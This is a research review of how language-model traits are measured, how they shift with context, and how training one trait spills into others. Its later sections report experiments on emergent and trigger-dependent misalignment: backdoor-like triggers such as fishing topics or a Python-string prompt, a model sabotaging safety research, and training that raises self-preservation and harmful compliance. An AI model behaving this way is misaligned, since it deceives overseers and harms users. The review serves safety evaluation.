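Two traits that both improve over the years will correlate in any sample that mixes old and new models. Bosnjakovic compared successive major versions from four labs, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and found that the newer model showed less of the failing being measured in 26 of 30 comparisons. Minor updates, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, showed no such pattern. The reported significance (*p* = 0.00003) treats the 30 comparisons as independent, but they come from only four pairs of models, and a new version that is better overall will do better on most failings at once. A fairer test counts each pair once. The newer model did better overall in all four pairs, which would happen by chance one time in 16.

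The direction of change can also depend on the lab. Affonso found that cooperation fell over successive OpenAI models and rose over successive Google ones. The headline drop at OpenAI, from 50.3% to 1.5%, compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell eightfold, from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3%. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8%.

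A single adjustment for release date would do little because the two trends would largely cancel out. Analysts can instead fit a separate trend for each lab or compare only models released at about the same time. They can also correlate changes between generations to see whether the labs whose models gained most in honesty also gained most in refusal. But a new training recipe can change many traits at once, so even correlated changes do not prove a link inside the model.

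### Common descent

In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented correlations between marriage customs and rules of descent across hundreds of societies. Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent, since neighbouring societies might have copied their customs from a common source. Anthropologists call this *Galton's problem*.

Traits can correlate across language models because some of the models were built from the same original. Suppose one original model happens to be honest and strict about harmful requests, while another is neither. If developers build ten slightly different models from each, a table of all 20 will show an almost perfect correlation between honesty and refusal. But the table contains only two independent cases, so the correlation could be due to chance.

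Models can be related through a common ancestor, such as an open model that several companies adapt, through overlapping pretraining data, or through learning from another model's output. Africa and Irving cite experiments in which a student model picked up its teacher's preferences from training data that seemed unrelated to them. Hunter and colleagues saw a Llama model drift toward the traits of one of the models whose text it learned from.

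The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise result. If *n* models form families of *k* members each, then for testing whether two traits are correlated it is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the shares of each trait's variance that lie between families. Here is the result for a study the size of Petrova and Burden's, with 24 models from nine developers, if each developer counts as a family:

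| Share of variance between families | Effective number of models | Range in which two unrelated traits usually correlate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | −0.40 to 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 17 | −0.48 to 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 12 | −0.58 to 0.58 |
| 1 | 9 | −0.66 to 0.66 |

Kinship between models makes large correlations of either sign more likely to arise by chance, but on its own it doesn't favor positive ones. It therefore can't easily explain why 95% of the correlations in Petrova and Burden's table are positive, unless a few families happen to be good or bad at everything. That is a real possibility, because their ranking of models closely tracked which developer made them.

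The formula also assumes that models from different labs are unrelated, and they may not be. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite evidence that models from different leading labs choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. To try to predict from ordinary text which models will fail together, they collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a program saved by compressing two models' replies together instead of separately. Once corrected for how often each character appears, the saving indicates how similarly the two models arrange text.

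Pairs of models that wrote more similar text tended to share more wrong answers on ten benchmarks. The partial rank correlation between text distance and shared errors was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. The effect is modest, but it had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. Similar text doesn't prove common descent, because two unrelated models can converge on one style. A measure like this could still help when developers keep secret how models are related, because it gives each pair a degree of similarity instead of a yes-or-no label for "same lab".

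Tieman and Markou estimated their uncertainty interval by drawing random samples of models rather than pairs. Each of their 38 models appears in 37 of the 703 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent. A study of traits can similarly resample whole developers or keep one model from each family. Dropping one developer at a time, as Contreras did, shows whether any one family dominates the results but does not make the remaining models independent.

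Tables of released models are a weak basis for deciding whether traits remain linked after adjusting for the known causes. With 24 models from nine developers, subtracting each developer's average and adjusting for capability and release date leaves so little information that two unrelated traits could still correlate anywhere between about −0.53 and 0.53. Petrova and Burden's average correlation, 0.54, would be barely outside that range.

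### Response bias

On questionnaires, response bias alone can make unrelated traits correlate across models. A model that tends to give high ratings will look anxious when it rates anxious statements and sociable when it rates sociable ones.

Psychologists detect this by mixing two kinds of statement. A *forward* item such as "I worry about things" raises the score for neuroticism when a person agrees, while a *reverse* item such as "I keep my cool" lowers it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this test to 56 models. They treat each answer as the sum of the scale's midpoint *m*, the trait, the bias *b* and some noise. If θ is the model's true position on the trait, its average answers to forward items (*F*) and to reverse items (*R*) should be

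$$F = \theta + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction. Solving for each gives

$$\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - m$$

For example, a model that averages 4.3 on forward items and 3.3 on reverse items, on a scale with a midpoint of 3, has a trait score of 3.5 and a bias of 0.8. Someone who gave it only the forward items would score it at 4.3 and conclude that it was highly neurotic.

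The same logic works for a whole group. If the members differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, so the correlation ρ between the two averages is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. Provided that trait and bias are independent, bias accounts for this share of the variance between members, leaving noise aside:

$$\pi_b = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

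On a standard 300-item personality test, the correlation for neuroticism was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models. Bias therefore accounts for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across all five traits, it accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% between models. Excluding the five models that gave the same number in reply to every statement lowers the models' range only to about 78–87%.

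Most of the 56 models were open ones with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary. Across several personality and risk tests, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average person. The 81–90% figure may therefore overstate the problem for the strongest current models. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. Some models leaned toward high numbers and others toward low ones, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the bias.

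The formulas also predict how strongly two unrelated traits will correlate. A trait score that combines both kinds of item equals θ + (1 − 2*p*)*b*, where *p* is the proportion of reverse items. Suppose that bias makes up 85% of the variance, both questionnaires have the same *p*, each model has the same bias on both, and noise is negligible:

| Reverse items in both questionnaires | Correlation between two unrelated traits |
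|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| A quarter | 0.59 |
| Half | 0 |

If one questionnaire has only forward items and the other only reverse items, the correlation is −0.85. Bias can therefore explain negative correlations as well as positive ones, including some of those between Contreras's factors.

Bias can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Researchers often treat correlation between a scale's items as a sign of reliability. Meyer and colleagues found that, across 29 scales and tasks, the average correlation between items in language models' answers depended almost entirely on the proportion of reverse items (*r* = −0.95). It averaged 0.61 where there were few or no reverse items and fell to about zero where reverse and regular items were balanced. Among people, the relationship was much weaker (−0.41), and answers remained consistent on balanced scales.

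Models differ in ways that response bias can't explain. Kriegmair analysed 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words, on scales such as how exciting or how moral each word is. On average, 16.9% of the variance came from how individual models differed on particular words, separate from any general tendency in their ratings. These differences were consistent across scales, since a model's deviations on one scale were best predicted by its own deviations on the others. Whether these differences in word ratings extend to behaviour is still unknown.

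Balancing the items removes most of the bias from trait scores, and calculating *b* for each model shows how large that bias was. Randomly reordering the answer options similarly reduces bias in multiple-choice tests. Bosnjakovic did this and also wrote a second false-balance test with the scale reversed. OpenAI scored best and Meta worst on both versions, which would be unlikely if the models were simply favouring one end of the scale.

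Response bias is mainly a problem for questionnaires because they turn a model's choice of number directly into a trait score. In Petrova and Burden's tests, the model writes free text in a conversation and never sees a scale, so it can't favour one end of it. The bias depends on the answer format, so behavioural tests can have it too. Meyer and colleagues found the same bias in gambling tasks, where a model that tends to pick the option labelled "B" will look reckless if the risky option is always B.

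Free text has a roughly similar problem, however. A model that refuses almost everything will pass every test of refusing harmful requests, whatever the subject, so scores on those tests will correlate. Harmless requests that sound dangerous can serve as reverse items. Without them, some of the correlation among Petrova and Burden's safety scores may reflect general caution rather than good judgement.

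## How one model's traits change with context

Averaging a model's scores across contexts treats the differences between contexts as noise. Psychologists long treated differences between situations the same way, until a dispute over whether human traits exist led them to study those differences more closely.

### The person–situation debate

*‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’*, a legal paper on character, recounts how researchers in the 1920s gave about 8,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat. Children who inflated their scores on a written test did not reliably cheat on a puzzle. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that such findings made the idea of broad traits untenable, with the possible exception of intelligence. Behaviour in one situation rarely correlated with behaviour in another at more than 0.30 to 0.40. Zhao and colleagues based their threshold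 for consistent habits in agents on this low ceiling.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person and that averages over many acts are much more consistent. If any two acts correlate at $r$, the averages of two separate sets of $k$ acts correlate at

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If single acts correlate at *r* = 0.3, sets of five acts correlate at 0.68 and sets of 20 at 0.90. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, people who call someone shy are usually describing how that person acts over the long run, not on one occasion.

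But averaging doesn't make single acts easier to predict. Even a perfectly measured average would correlate with one new act at only √0.3, or about 0.55. Epstein's method can identify the children who cheat most overall, but it can't predict with much confidence whether one of them will cheat on the next puzzle. Situations didn't predict behavior any better. David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on situations, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, into correlations of around 0.30 to 0.40.

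Mischel later looked for consistency in how a person's behaviour varies across situations. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) proposed that people differ in their stable "if this situation, then that behaviour" profiles. One child may hit back when teased but obey when an adult warns them, while another ignores teasing but defies adults. Both may be equally aggressive on average, but a teacher who knows their profiles can predict their behaviour better than one who knows only the average.

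Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, shows how to measure these profiles. Here are his example scores for the anxiety of three people in three situations:

| | Speech | First date | Funeral | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Mean | 4.3 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

The *person-by-situation interaction* is a score minus the person's mean and the situation's mean, plus the overall mean. For Person 1 at a funeral it is 9 − 6.7 − 7.3 + 5.9 = 0.9, so this person is slightly more anxious at funerals than their general anxiety and the general effect of funerals would suggest. Person 1's interaction on a first date is −1.8. Across the table, the interaction accounts for half of the variance, situations 41% and persons only 9%. The interaction corresponds to the term $M \times C$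 in the sum for language models.

### Two questions about models

For language models, the debate splits into the questions of whether a model keeps its rank among other models from one context to the next, and whether its own traits rise and fall together across contexts. A model can keep its rank even if its traits move in opposite directions. Suppose model P scores 90, 80 and 70 for honesty in tutoring, coding and role play, and 60, 70 and 80 for refusal. Model Q scores ten points lower on everything. P beats Q on both traits in every context, so the ranking is stable, but within each model honesty and refusal correlate at −1 across the three contexts.

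Both questions matter only if context changes a model's behaviour appreciably, and the best evidence that it does comes from choices.

### How far one model's choices shift

Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose between every pair of 50 possible outcomes, such as averting a death in Europe, owing someone $10,000 or a nuclear war breaking out. Each model made each choice 20 times in each of five contexts, which ranged from a bare question to a video script. The models also chose between countries, bringing the total to over 1.2 million decisions.

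From these choices, the researchers estimated a *utility* for each outcome, which is higher when the model chooses that outcome more often. They set the utility of "no change" to zero. The ratio of two utilities is an exchange rate. If averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5, the model values averting the death twice as much as receiving the money. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the largest of the five exchange rates by the smallest. The median result was 2.47. It was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.68) and lowest for the small Llama model (1.69).

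The figure of 2.47 overstates the typical change, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if context makes no difference. The typical shift between two contexts was 1.55-fold. Some of the measured shift also comes from the reasoning that models wrote before choosing. When one model, Qwen3, had to choose immediately, its median shift between the extremes was only 1.36-fold, although its exchange rate between money and human life still varied 1.79-fold.

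The effect of context is still larger than noise. In the experiment with countries, changing the task significantly altered a larger Llama model's preferences in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the prompt did so in 10%, and changing the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks words, did so in 5%, about what chance would produce.

The models' rankings of all 50 outcomes were still similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. World events were the most stable group, with nuclear war and mass extinction near the bottom for every model. Most changes in rank were among outcomes of similar value, such as saving different animals or saving lives in different regions, but some of these changes matter for safety. In school essays, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the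 seven regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

### Whether models keep their rank

If a context shifts every model equally, their ranking doesn't change. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether rankings hold across formats by ranking the nine models from their writing experiment on six emotions and five personality traits in each of five formats. Kendall's *W* for agreement among a trait's five rankings averaged 0.66, which corresponds to a rank correlation of just under 0.6 between two formats. Chance would give a *W* of about 0.20.

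Agreement ranged from 0.90 for surprise to 0.36 for fear. One model ranked first for extraversion in all five formats, whereas four different models ranked first for joy, depending on the format. On average, a model's highest and lowest ranks on a trait differed by more than three places out of nine.

The models' scores were so close together that a slight change could move a model several places, so these unstable rankings don't mean that the models behaved very differently. In 131 of 990 comparisons between two formats, a model's rank changed by clearly more than sampling error would explain. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such rankings are noisier than they look, and base their stronger claims on the experiments with choices.

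Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, found a larger effect of context, but they told the models whom to portray. They combined five models with five persona prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) to make 25 characters. The characters answered questions and judged one another's answers against a written set of values, and a formula gave more weight to judges that scored well. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. This is evidence, as Chang and colleagues say, that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. But the shares depend on the prompts, and five milder personas would probably have left more of the variance to the models. The two shares also add up to 100%, so we can't tell from them whether a persona changes some models more than others.

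Lakey's review allows a rough comparison with people.

| Individuals and scores | Individual | Context | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, traits in texts | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Five models with persona prompts, values | 21% | 79% | Not separated |
| People, anxiety (22 samples) | 8% | 7% | 17% |
| Dutch and Italian students, Big Five | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Dutch students, Big Five | 20% | 12% | 20% |

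The rows for people add up to much less than 100% because they leave out noise. The models' scores are averages over 500 texts, so they contain little noise. Of the variance from the three listed sources, the interaction accounts for 20% in the models' texts and 33% to 53% in people. Models may therefore react more uniformly to a change of situation than people do. But the comparison is loose, because people described their own feelings in situations such as quarrels and funerals, while the models only changed writing format.

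Safety rankings can also change with the kind of conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on risks to teenagers. InternLM2.5-20B did best on single questions and GLM-4-32B did best on four-turn conversations. The two tests used different scenarios, so the top model could have changed because of the content as well as the length of the conversation. Even GLM-4-32B did badly in 60% of the conversations in which a user built up a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy.

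### Whether traits move together

Researchers have studied rankings much more than whether one model's traits move together. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying this second question in *PTCBench*. They gave models a Big Five questionnaire in 12 imagined contexts, made up of six places (such as a bar or a workplace) and six life events (such as a divorce or losing a job). Without a context, the trait scores, which can reach 60, barely changed over five repetitions.

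When the researchers changed the place, several traits moved at once, but in different combinations. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose by up to 10 points on both openness and extraversion. GPT-4o-mini tended to fall by about 2 points on conscientiousness and rise by up to 5 on neuroticism. The study also tested GPT-4o-mini inside two *agent frameworks*, software that runs a model as an agent. In CAMEL, conscientiousness and extraversion each fell by about 4 to 6 points. In AutoGen, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20. The model's weights were the same in all three setups, so the surrounding software must have caused these differences.

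The study is weak evidence about dispositions because the prompts told the models to consider the context, so a model might answer as it expects a recently divorced person to answer. Self-descriptions also predict behaviour poorly. Twelve contexts are too few to estimate how strongly two traits are linked, since the correlation between two unrelated traits will usually fall anywhere between −0.58 and 0.58. Contexts, unlike models, are easy to add, and with 60 of them the range would narrow to about −0.25 to 0.25.

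### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

Some of the clearest differences between contexts are between talking and acting. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave models each harmful request as an ordinary chat message and in two versions with tools. Five models refused 44% to 76% of the chat messages, but they often failed to refuse the same requests when they could carry them out with a tool. The gap was not consistently smaller in larger models. It probably exists because developers train and test refusal mostly on text. The study found that suppression of the internal direction linked to refusal explained only part of the failure.

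Training can create such a gap, or at least leave one behind. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then begun to misbehave more generally. Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI, says in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that one such model tried to sabotage safety research when it worked on a real codebase. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models safety training on chat-like prompts, misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests of agents at work. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 40% of runs might still do so in 28%.

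MacDiarmid and colleagues call this *context-dependent misalignment*. A lab that tested only conversations would have concluded that its safety training had worked completely. The training lowered the model's average rate of misbehaviour but widened the gap between contexts, so a single "safety" score would depend mainly on how many of the tests involved tools.

### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

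Dubiński and colleagues, who belong to or work with Evans's group, have produced models whose misbehaviour is even harder to find. Their work builds on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They tested three common remedies. Each made the models look well behaved on standard questions, but the misbehaviour returned when the prompt resembled the training data. The researchers call this *conditional misalignment*.

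One remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. They then asked it eight open questions in two versions, one that mentioned fish or the sea and one that didn't. The model never gave a misaligned answer to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about the maritime industry. Evans gives advice to steal cargo from ships as an example. The rate was 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip and zero for a user bored on a road trip. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

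The effect was stronger with code. The researchers trained models on a mixture of code containing hidden security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. When flawed code made up 20% of the mixture and a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was flawed code.

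Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. A GPT-4o model that had first been trained only on flawed code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions after further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. With the Python prompt, the rate was 0.41%, still low but about ten times higher than without the prompt.

The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem requested, so the model has less reason to adopt it as its general character. Evans's group had earlier trained GPT-4.1 on harmless biographical facts that together matched Adolf Hitler, using a distinctive answer format. When prompted with that format, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of replies. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the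 instruction in the test prompt, seven of their ten models made the claim in at most 1% of replies, but putting it back raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters triggered the claim in some models.

These experiments probably show larger effects than a lab would see. The researchers fine-tuned models on small, deliberately bad data sets, and the effects shrank when the training was more realistic. In a related experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 11.6% of the time after learning from its own replies, compared with 21.6% after learning from another model's. Adding written reasoning to the training data cut the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. But the rates did not reach zero, and commercial training data come from many sources that could contain an unnoticed trigger.

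In the earlier sum, a trigger acts almost entirely through the interaction $M \times C$. The Python prompt doesn't make an ordinary model misbehave, and the altered model behaves well without it. But when a trigger is present, the altered model gives harmful advice, expresses extreme opinions and deceives more often. These traits would therefore rise and fall together within the altered model, while its scores on standard questions would look normal.

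Averaging over many situations, as Epstein recommended, does little to reveal misalignment that appears only in rare contexts. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand involves fishing and that the model gives a misaligned answer in 8.7% of those. A test of 10,000 random conversations would have about a 42% chance of containing no misaligned answers, yet a million real conversations would contain about 87. A larger test would estimate the average more precisely, but the average would still be close to zero. To find the problem, testers would need a reason to ask about fishing specifically.

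### When behaving differently is consistent

Context sensitivity is often desirable. Suppose a model tells a nurse the maximum safe dose of a medicine but refers a distressed teenager who asks the same question to someone who can help. Both responses follow from one policy of giving people the information that serves their wellbeing. This is the kind of stable "if–then" profile that Mischel and Shoda described. The shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found may partly be of this kind, since a model drafting a Reddit post may choose what it expects the poster to say. They acknowledge that they can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants.

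Psychologists call different acts *functionally equivalent* when they express the same trait. An agreeable person may comfort a friend and compromise with a colleague, for example. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for something similar inside an 8-billion-parameter model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to compare opposite reactions to the same situations. One feature was active for 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones. After the researchers reworded the examples, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature responds to meaning more than wording.

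Strengthening or weakening such features shifted the model's advice toward or away from the matching trait in a separate set of situations. So one internal variable can influence many different acts. But the researchers changed these features artificially in a single small model, so we don't know how much they shape that model's ordinary behaviour.

The grading method determines whether appropriate variation counts as inconsistency. Hunter and colleagues' scales measure how much a model complies, so the replies to the nurse and the teenager would get very different scores. Petrova and Burden's rubric grades quality, so it could give both replies full marks.

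The defence works only if a relevant feature of the situation explains the difference. A nurse's job is relevant to a question about doses, but mentioning a fishing trip doesn't justify dangerous advice, and a harmful request doesn't become acceptable because the model can carry it out with a tool. Researchers can test for this by deciding in advance which features should matter, then changing the relevant and irrelevant ones separately. Some cases would still be disputed. For example, a school essay may legitimately argue that stopping an AI from modifying itself matters more than saving a life, but a user who asks Claude for help with such an essay may not realise that the assignment has affected which side Claude takes.

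## How training one trait shifts others in the same model

In 2025, a team that included Jan Betley and Owain Evans trained language models to answer simple programming requests with code that had security flaws. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. The team called this *emergent misalignment*. The experiments on hidden triggers in the previous section build on this work. Narrow training can also have broad effects that aren't malicious. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use outdated names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states.

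Both results are examples of spillover, and neither has an obvious cause in the training data. Developers who can't predict spillover don't know what else will change when they train a model to be more honest or cooperative. Most earlier work documented such effects one at a time, but Hunter and colleagues measured them for every pair of traits in a large set.

### Pushing 24 traits one at a time

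Researchers trained models toward each of 24 traits, one at a time, and measured what happened to the other 23. The traits include agreeableness, cooperation, risk affinity, spitefulness, power-seeking and the tendency to claim sentience. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, a small chat model; its base model; and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which is about 13 times larger.

| Method | How it pushes the model toward a trait | Models |
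|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to show the trait | Qwen, Nemotron |
| Few-shot prompting | Eight example answers placed before the question | Qwen, Qwen base |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training on 50 example answers | All three |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for replies that a judge model scores high on the trait | All three |

Only the last two methods change the model's weights. For each trait B, spillover is the score after the push minus the score before it:

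$$S_{M,E}(A \to B) = z_B(M \text{ after method } E \text{ pushes it toward } A) - z_B(M)$$

To compute the score $z_B$, the researchers convert the judge's 0–100 rating *s* of each reply to a *logit*, $\ln\frac{s+0.5}{100.5-s}$, which stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 55 counts as 0.20 and a rise from 90 to 95 counts as 0.70, because a model that already scores 90 has little room left to rise. The researchers average the logits over the test questions for trait B and divide by their standard deviation across the model and all the versions of it that the method produced. A spillover of 1 therefore means trait B rose by one standard deviation.

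The four methods gave 240 runs, one for each combination of trait, method and model. The researchers excluded 24 (10%) because the method moved the target trait by less than 0.2. The failures followed a pattern. Supervised fine-tuning failed to raise neuroticism in any of the three models, and it failed to raise agreeableness, care for the user or care for animals in either post-trained model. It raised those last three traits in the base model, so the post-trained models were probably already close to the maximum. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a lab tries to make a kind assistant kinder.

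In the successful runs, the other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target trait (a median ratio of 0.27). Pushing the target trait harder also tended to shift the other traits more.

### Three factors inside each model

Hunter and colleagues looked for structure in these changes by running a factor analysis on the altered versions of each model, using the 19 traits that correspond best to human psychology. Three factors explained about half of the variance.

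| Factor | Traits with the largest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk affinity (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) |
| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), care for the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68), care for animals (0.59) |
| 3 | Honesty-humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

The same factors appeared in all three models. The evidence for this is Tucker's congruence, which Contreras also used to compare factors. For two factors with loadings $x_i$ and $y_i$ on trait *i*, it is

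$$\varphi = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum x_i^2 \, \sum y_i^2}}$$

Congruence is calculated like a correlation, but without subtracting the means. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on another correlate at −1, but their congruence is 1.45/1.49, or 0.97. Two general factors on which every trait loads strongly in the same direction will therefore always look similar by this measure. The three factors here are less likely to match by chance, because each has large loadings on some traits and small or negative ones on others.

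Hunter and colleagues compared each model's factors with the consensus of the other two models and found a congruence of at least 0.92 in every comparison. By convention, 0.85 to 0.95 is good agreement. Shuffled data produced values up to about 0.58.

The number of factors is less certain. Parallel analysis supported three factors for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but only one or two when the researchers used just the 14 to 18 versions of each model made by supervised fine-tuning. The three-factor result therefore depends on pooling prompted and trained versions. All three models were also given the same example answers, which may explain some of the agreement between them.

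Self-preservation hardly loaded on any factor (−0.07 on the nearest one), and it was also separate from Petrova and Burden's general factor across models. Yet it was the worrying trait that training on harmless traits raised most often, so a low loading doesn't mean that training leaves a trait unchanged.

### Predicting spillover

Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of forecasting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. They scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the measured effects, meaning the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of raw values.

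| Forecast of how training trait A changes trait B | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Effect of the same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| Effect of a system prompt for A on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect on B of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Effect of reinforcement learning for A on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | 0.35 |
| Effect of training on neutral examples | 0.34 |
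| Correlation between the matching traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| Effect on A of training B (the mirrored experiment) | 0.18 |

A system prompt takes almost no effort to test and scored 0.58, so it is a useful first check before training. Few-shot prompting was less dependable, scoring 0.67 for the Qwen base model and 0.16 for the chat model.

Claude received a description of the experiment and definitions of the traits, but none of the results. In some conditions, it also received a theory of how fine-tuning generalizes. No theory clearly did better than letting Claude choose its own approach. The fine-tuned models did slightly worse when they forecast their own changes, getting the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's best forecasts.

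For the human forecast, the researchers matched each trait to its nearest counterpart in personality research, and Claude based its predictions on the published correlations. For example, people high in honesty-humility tend to be low in narcissism, so training a model on the first should reduce the second. The forecast did better (0.41) on the pairs with the strongest links in people. It failed for self-preservation (−0.14), which has no clear human counterpart.

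Many effects run in only one direction, so the mirrored experiment did not work. Training on honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training on narcissism left honesty-humility almost unchanged (−0.08). If the experiment had worked, a lab could train a copy of its model to be spiteful, see which harmless traits rose, and avoid training for those. Spillover from reinforcement learning was much more symmetric, and the mirrored experiment reached 0.56 there.

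### What transfers between models

The best forecast in the table predicts how cooperation training will change Nemotron's punitiveness from how the same training changed punitiveness in the two Qwen models. Its success is not evidence that across-model structure predicts spillover, because that structure comes from comparing finished models, not from training experiments.

Suppose three models start with identical scores for cooperation and punitiveness. The two traits have no correlation across these models because neither varies. Cooperation training could still raise punitiveness by 0.6 in each model, in which case the results from any two would perfectly predict the result in the third. Traits can also correlate across models even if training one doesn't shift the other, as in the earlier example of labs that differ in their effort on safety.

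A direct test would use a correlation matrix like Petrova and Burden's to check, pair by pair, whether training one trait shifts the traits it correlates with across models. Hunter and colleagues did not run this test, and three models are too few to estimate the correlations it would need.

Even as a measure of how well experiments transfer, 0.71 is probably too high. All three models were trained on the same 50 examples per trait, answered the same test questions and were scored by the same judge, and two of them are versions of one model. Some of the transfer may also be unrelated to the trait being trained, since the average effect of training on *other* traits already reaches 0.58.

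### Drift toward the base model

Hunter and colleagues call that average effect *drift*. Whichever trait they trained, Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more (+0.72), comply more often with harmful requests (+0.56) and show less care for the user (−0.99).

Trait scores tended to drift toward the base model's. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model's scores and the chat model's. Part of this correlation could arise because scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise and scores near the bottom have little room to fall, but it was still 0.72 after the researchers controlled for the starting score. A plausible explanation is that almost any fine-tuning partly undoes the post-training that turned the base model into an assistant. The researchers show this pattern only for Qwen3.5-9B.

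Traits also shifted in control copies of Qwen trained only on neutral examples, about half as far as in typical spillover. These shifts again resembled the difference from the base model, though less closely (0.43).

Drift moves many traits within a model together without any particular link between them, much as a shared training recipe does across models.

### Harmless training with worrying side effects

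Several effects were large and had the same sign in all three models. The figures are averages over the models after supervised fine-tuning.

| Training on | Raised |
|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation (+1.10) |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests (+0.84), punitiveness (+0.62) |
| Risk affinity | Compliance with harmful requests (+0.65) |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation (+0.57) |
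| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness (+0.56) |

Some of these shifts make sense after the fact. A character that describes itself as having experiences has something to lose by being switched off, and a very cooperative assistant may cooperate with bad requests too. But cooperation training also made the models less agreeable and less caring toward the user (−0.52 each), the opposite of what we would expect from human personality. Across all the effects of cooperation training, the human forecast correlated at −0.44 with the results.

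Drift probably explains part of the cooperation effect. Qwen's compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.56 on average whatever the training, so cooperation training may add fairly little. The study also covers 552 ordered pairs of different traits per model with only one run of each, so the largest effects are probably somewhat exaggerated. The results agree across three models, so these effects are unlikely to be pure noise.

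For a lab, the practical lesson is to repeat its safety tests after any fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on something as innocent as cooperation.

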